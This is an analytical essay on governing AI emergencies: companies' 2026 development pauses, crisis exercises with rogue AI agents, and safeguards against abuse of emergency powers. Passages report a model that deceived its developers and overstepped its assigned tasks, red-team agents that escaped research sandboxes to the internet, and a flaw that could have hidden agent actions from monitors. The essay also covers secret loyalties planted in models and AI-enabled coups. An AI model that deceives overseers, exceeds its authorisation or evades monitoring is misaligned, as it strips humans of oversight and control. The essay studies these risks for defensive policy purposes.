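In February 2026, as Zhang and colleagues noted, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. This is usually the first example given of organisations abandoning safety commitments, but Anthropic and OpenAI still held back work several times over the rest of the year.

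| When | What the company did | Reason it gave | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training of powerful models | Safety, after the Hugging Face intrusion | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | OpenAI released a successor in November |
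| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model | A higher safety standard, not an incident | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product it was about to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a report that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

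OpenAI was delayed by less than two months. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI was therefore soon selling a model with riskier abilities. The rating does not mean that OpenAI failed to fix the fault, because it describes what the model can do, not how well it follows instructions.

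Anthropic's delay is harder for a sceptic to explain, because no incident forced it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's record stock market debut. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

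Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and later chose to delay anyway, so neither making the pledge nor dropping it was a good guide to what the company would do. Public pressure, the summer's incidents or the managers' own judgement may have mattered more, but planners can't rely on any of these.

The companies also decided for themselves when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. None of the steps in the table withdrew a product that customers were already using. OpenAI launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during its September pause. An emergency might require a company to cut off paying customers within the hour, and nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would do that.

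Commitments can also weaken gradually. In August OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. After a year without incidents, managers might well want some of that capacity back.

### What crisis exercises have found

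Early exercises treated AI systems mainly as targets. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gathered companies including OpenAI and Nvidia at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for the federal government's first simulation of an AI security incident. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), participants concluded that an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

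RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise made AI the attacker. Smith and colleagues ran it four times starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All of them played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

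In the first half, a cyber attack spreads through self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur abroad. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when investigators confirm that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

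The participants struggled mainly because the right response depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI system was, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both, and mobilising against China in the first week would have made cooperation much harder in the second.

Other problems came up when they tried to act:

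- They wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but did not know which those were or whether the government could do it.
- They wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- In one run, participants realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications they needed to coordinate the response.
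- Some wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines. Others warned that people might wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Participants did agree on some "no-regret" actions, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

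RAND designed the exercise to collect ideas, not to measure performance. Its report does not record how long decisions took or whether the chosen actions would have worked. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The officials had no AI responders to supervise, so planners can learn little from the exercise about a joint response.

European officials had similar problems in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyber attacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also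 had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them.

In this scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a failure and damaging the company. Governments can therefore face the same temptation as companies to put off a decision that would hurt their own interests.

### Would preparation help?

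Triggers agreed in advance would have spared the European officials part of their debate. They are less effective at restraining a company that writes its own, because it can also rewrite them. In his November essay, Amodei called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. A company could not drop a legal trigger by editing its own policy, though it could lobby for a lenient one. A badly placed trigger can also make a crisis worse, as China's stock market circuit breaker may have done in 2016.

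Drills are most useful when they can fail. Before OpenAI ended its September pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. It repaired the faults before training resumed on 1 October.

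OpenAI judged the results of that drill itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

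Drills can reveal faults, but passing 20 in a row doesn't show that a team is reliable. A team with a true failure rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 20 passes can rule out only failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure, all of them as hard as the real emergency. No government will hold that many full exercises, but a company could test an automatic shutdown 300 times in a few weeks.

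Spare staff reduce the delay before anyone looks at an alert. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average of 1.8 an hour, and one person needs 30 minutes on average to review each. That person is busy 90% of the time. In a standard queueing model, the average alert then waits 4.5 hours before its review begins. A second person cuts the average wait to about eight minutes. The wait is part of the time taken to decide, so its length could determine whether a response prevents irreversible harm.

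Each of the two employees would be busy only 45% of the time, so a manager looking for savings might decide that one is unnecessary. Regulators could limit waiting time and use unannounced test alerts to check compliance. A company would then have to keep the second person or meet the limit another way.

Simple default actions, such as OpenAI's new rule to pause when in doubt, need the least judgement during an emergency. If software applied such a rule, people and AI would handle separate parts of the job, the arrangement that did better in the newer experiments.

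Some defaults would be much more disruptive. Isolating a data centre could interrupt hospitals and banks, so even a "no-regret" action needs a time limit. No default could have settled whether the officials in RAND's exercise should confront China or ask for its help, so they would still have had to decide quickly and with incomplete evidence.

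## Whether the response would concentrate power

To stop a dangerous AI system quickly, someone needs the authority to cut off data centres, suspend accounts and command powerful AI responders. Critics worry that people will misuse this authority. Governments could keep emergency powers after the danger has passed, developers could write safety rules that exclude their rivals, and whoever commands the AI responders could use them to seize control of a country.

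### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines that someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction with materials that anyone can get. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment. Governments would therefore have to notice these people's preparations and stop them in time.

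To show what that might take, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that governments could watch the whole world for about $140 per person a year, which would total less than 1% of global output.

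He also expects that if attackers destroyed a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million worldwide were a plotter, that would mean imprisoning 830,000 innocent people along with 8,300 plotters.

Such a surveillance system would take years to build, but governments might have only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore raises the option of building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky. He does not say whether the risk is worth taking, because his paper sets out one reason for surveillance and leaves most of the reasons against it to others.

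The argument depends on a technology that lets almost anyone kill millions, and there is no good evidence that AI has provided one. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were no more likely than those without it to complete the full laboratory sequence. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. The critique is probably right, but in Bostrom's scenario a few would be enough. It also questions whether technology has to keep advancing, which is more useful because restricting a few laboratories or companies would intrude on far fewer people than watching everyone.

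A joint response needs much less surveillance than the Panopticon, since it mainly involves monitoring AI agents, many of which run on computers that a few companies control. But people tell AI systems about their health, politics and legal troubles. A monitor that reads their sessions for signs of a biological weapon could also search for plans to organise a strike. Governments could require a warrant before a company identifies a user, with an exception for immediate danger to life.

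### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), calls governments' impulse to grab power in a crisis the "stomp reflex". CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021) introduces an interview with him about the tighter laws and increased surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The worry is that governments will abuse such powers if nobody checks them, and that exceptional rules will quickly become normal.

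Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if a country had a 5% chance of democratic decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), its chance under an emergency would be about 8%.

The study does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A war, a coup attempt or a leader who already wants more power could lead to both. Turkey declared an emergency in July 2016 after a failed coup, and in April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency. But the government had already been pressuring journalists and judges for years. To isolate the effect of the declaration, researchers would need to know what the government would have done without it.

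Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it worse. In a revised edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), they put more emphasis on emergencies as a tool leaders can use to weaken democratic institutions while appearing to respect the constitution.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare. To their surprise, they also found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. These findings are also correlations, but they give planners a reason to doubt that more power automatically saves more lives.

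An American president can declare an emergency at will and so gain access to more than 100 special provisions, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 to pay for a border wall. Lührmann and Rooney warned in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that this could lead to further democratic decline, although they considered American democracy much more robust than Turkey's.

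Limits on formal emergencies may also miss the more important changes. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism endangers democracy more through the growth of a repressive security apparatus and the rise of populist politics than through emergency powers. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that amounted to undeclared rule by decree. An AI monitoring agency could similarly expand its work year after year without anyone declaring an emergency.

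### Safety rules that favour the largest developers

A company can gain from a safety rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. A $1 million audit would take 0.002% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year, and 2% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The smaller company might also struggle to find an auditor, since there are few and the largest developers can book them first.

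Under developers' access programmes for verified defenders, a start-up that competes with a developer has to ask that developer for access. An organisation that builds its emergency plan around one company's model may also find it hard to change supplier.

Liability protection is worth most to the companies that could face the largest claims. If the law protected only audited companies, a small developer that could not afford an audit would be more exposed to lawsuits than audited companies. The protection would also prevent victims from recovering some of their losses.

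None of this shows that developers support safety rules to exclude competitors. They can reply that the rules they support apply mainly to themselves. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. Anthropic's draft federal bill also puts its reporting duties on the largest developers. The companies add that without common rules, a careful developer may lose business to a careless one.

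This is a good answer to the claim that audits would crush small start-ups. It is less convincing for a mid-sized company, which might reach the threshold just as it became a serious competitor. It also doesn't address developers' control over defensive access. A government could reduce that control by setting the criteria for access itself and letting rejected applicants appeal.

Advocates of open models, which anyone can download and modify, think safety rules could concentrate power even if small companies are exempt. In a 2023 statement organised by Mozilla, Yann LeCun and other signatories rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent large-scale harm from AI. They warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. Advocates of open models can now point to Hugging Face, which needed one to investigate the July intrusion.

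Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall it or shut down the copies, and users can remove its safeguards. Responders would have to rely on computing providers to find dangerous uses. Governments could ask developers to delay releasing only the most capable open models, long enough for defenders to use them to repair software. Supporters of open models would still object that someone has to decide which models to delay.

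### How a small group could use AI to seize power

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Many were reluctant to use force, and legislators got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it.

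In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI becomes able to do the work of soldiers, officials and technical experts, so leaders no longer need people to carry out their orders.
2. A small group gains control of the AI systems that do this work.
3. The group uses them to take power, for example with military robots or cyber attacks, or by gradually weakening elections and courts.
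4. The people who would once have refused to help can no longer stop it.

The group could gain control in several ways. A head of state could openly order AI systems that obey only him. Senior staff at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models that no security test detects, and models that help build their successors could pass it on. Or a few people could keep for themselves a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons.

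Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup, and no army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI. Some evidence about detecting secret loyalties comes from a test with a much milder fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using the model's weights and training data. The fourth had only an ordinary customer's access and failed. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty would therefore probably need more than a customer's access, and someone who wanted to hide one would try harder than these researchers did.

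If a government gave an AI responder permission to disable servers across the country during an emergency, whoever commanded the responder could take a newspaper or an opposition party offline as easily as they could stop an escaped AI agent. A leader might also exaggerate a threat to get that permission. In a joint response, people hold the authority to decide. This protects the public from a rogue AI system, but it doesn't stop the person in charge from misusing the responder.

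Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers:

- set rules against using AI to seize power, and enforce them even against their own senior staff;
- audit their models for secret loyalties; and
- share their most capable systems with several independent organisations.

They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. If one supplier's model had a secret loyalty, the other suppliers' models might still refuse to take part, or might help to expose it.

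Some developers have begun to write rules against AI helping people take power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution tells its Claude models to refuse such help to anyone, including Anthropic. It does not cover every specialised model the company makes, and a government's crisis responder might well be specialised. A model that refuses illegitimate orders could also mistakenly refuse lawful ones, such as a shutdown order during a real emergency. It is probably safest to let a responder decline an order, but not prevent people from switching it off or using another tool.

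### Who controls the Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on his own authority. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted at the time that he had not said what powers it would have. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and according to Hindustan Times its members include Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. A later president could abolish it or change its purpose without asking Congress.

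Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or was a public relations exercise. Both mainly worry that the Force will do too little. Legislation would address that concern and would also limit the Force if it tried to do too much.

Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that putting the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge gives AI policy a strong national security dimension, and that the government is not presenting the Force as a conventional regulator. Clayton can compare a company's report with secret information about foreign governments, which would help identify who was behind an attack. But intelligence agencies work in secret, so outsiders would find it harder to check a claim that an emergency exists. The agencies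 may also want to keep some software flaws secret for spying, even though victims need them fixed.

The Justice Department has its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's Force. National Law Review (2026) reports that the task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle a case. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval. Central coordination could prevent prosecutors from working against each other, but it could also let political appointees protect a company they favour.

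Clayton says the Force will review current law and consider what Congress might do. He expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did with the risk models that banks and financial regulators worked out together. He also argues that moving quickly makes the country safer, because falling behind would increase the danger from its adversaries. In an interview reported by MeriTalk, he said the public wants the government to make developers deal with the harm they cause. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI systems that hack websites.

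This is a reasonable defence of a body that only studies the problem and makes recommendations. The Force's report is also due to cover civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation. The defence is weaker if the Force begins to direct a response. According to the charter cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Those authorities could include the president's emergency powers, which Congress did not design for AI. Discussion with companies also leaves out people who might need protection from the government. Congress could settle the question by listing what the Force may order in an emergency, for how long, and who may overrule it.

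### What each safeguard can stop

| Safeguard | Abuse it targets | How it could fail | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Keeping powers after the danger has passed | Leaders renew the powers routinely | None at first |
| Legislative approval | Rule by decree | Legislators cannot meet, or simply obey the leader | Hours or days, or none if they vote afterwards |
| Several keyholders | One person giving an illegitimate order | The same person appoints or threatens them all | Minutes |
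| Public logs | Secret misuse | Officials leave orders out | Almost none if publication comes later |
| Judicial review | Unlawful orders | Judges defer to the government or rule too late | Hours to weeks, or none if they rule afterwards |
| Independent AI systems | Orders outside the agreed limits | They share a fault, or the commander controls them too | Seconds |

An expiry date achieves little if the person who uses the power can also renew it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have kept the 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than 45 years. In Britain, emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. But The Justice Gap points out that a cynical government could reissue them every seven days, even if Parliament voted them down.

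Legislators can prevent this by making each renewal harder than the last. In 2004 the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed letting a president act alone for a week or two, after which a majority of Congress would have to agree. Further renewals, each for two months, would need 60%, then 70%, then 80% of the votes. This would not delay the first response, but after several months just over a fifth of legislators could end a search for an escaped agent even if the agent was still dangerous.

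Requiring several keyholders need not slow a response down much. Suppose each keyholder has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes and a 10% chance of going along with an abuse of power. If they act independently:

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough keyholders answer in time | Chance that enough would approve an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One person, acting alone | 90% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.9% |
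| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree makes abuse less likely than relying on one person, and it makes the response more reliable because it can go ahead even if two of them are asleep or unreachable. The protection against abuse depends on the keyholders being independent. If the president appointed all five and could dismiss them, the chance of abuse might be close to 10% again. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could run.

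Courts usually act too late to prevent a short shutdown. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avoid a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A late ruling can still return property and discourage later leaders from doing the same. If a shutdown order lasts longer than a few days, a judge on call could hold a first hearing while the shutdown continues.

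Judges and legislators need a reliable record of what officials ordered. An official log may contain details that would help an attacker, so the government might need to delay publication. Meanwhile, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code computed from the text. When the log is released months later, anyone could recompute the codes to check that no entry had been altered since. Fingerprints would not reveal an order that nobody wrote down, so the response software should create each entry automatically before it acts.

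An independent AI system could compare each order with the agreed limits. If it only alerted the legislature and the courts, it would not delay the response. Letting it block orders would prevent some abuses, but its mistakes could also stop legitimate actions. The system should come from a different supplier than the responder and answer to a different institution. But Kim and colleagues found that even models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

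These safeguards work best in combination. Three keyholders might approve a 72-hour shutdown that only the legislature could extend, while software logs every order. But someone has to enforce the limit if the leader ignores it. Courts and legislatures rely on police, soldiers and engineers to obey the law. If AI replaced those people, the safeguards could remain in law with nobody to carry them out. Governments therefore have a reason to keep people in charge of the physical switches, even where AI would be faster.

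### Whether an unprepared state would be harsher

Refusing to prepare might not protect anyone from abuse. Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project started in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a rushed, less well-intentioned one unnecessary.

A government can expand its powers quickly after an attack. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, a long law that widened surveillance in the United States, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress gave 16 of its provisions an expiry date, but made 14 of them permanent in 2006. This supports Bostrom's concern about rushed laws, but it does not show that an earlier plan would have led to a milder law, since frightened legislators might have used the plan and then added to it.

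Whether a plan would concentrate power depends mainly on how often leaders would misuse it when there was no emergency. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI emergency in the next decade. Without a plan, the government abuses its powers in half of such emergencies. With a plan, it does so in a fifth of them, but there is also a 5% chance that it misuses the plan if no emergency occurs.

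- Chance of abuse without a plan: 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.
- Chance of abuse with a plan: (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 8%.

The plan is slightly safer here, but if the chance of misuse without an emergency rose above 7.5%, having no plan would be safer. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for AI, and they would differ between a country with independent courts and one without.

The contents of the plan can also affect whether it concentrates power. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results are a warning against plans that mainly make an emergency easier to declare. A law that lets officials disconnect a specified AI system for 72 hours gives a leader much less to misuse than a general power over networks. The leader would also find it harder to claim that only the general power could deal with the threat.
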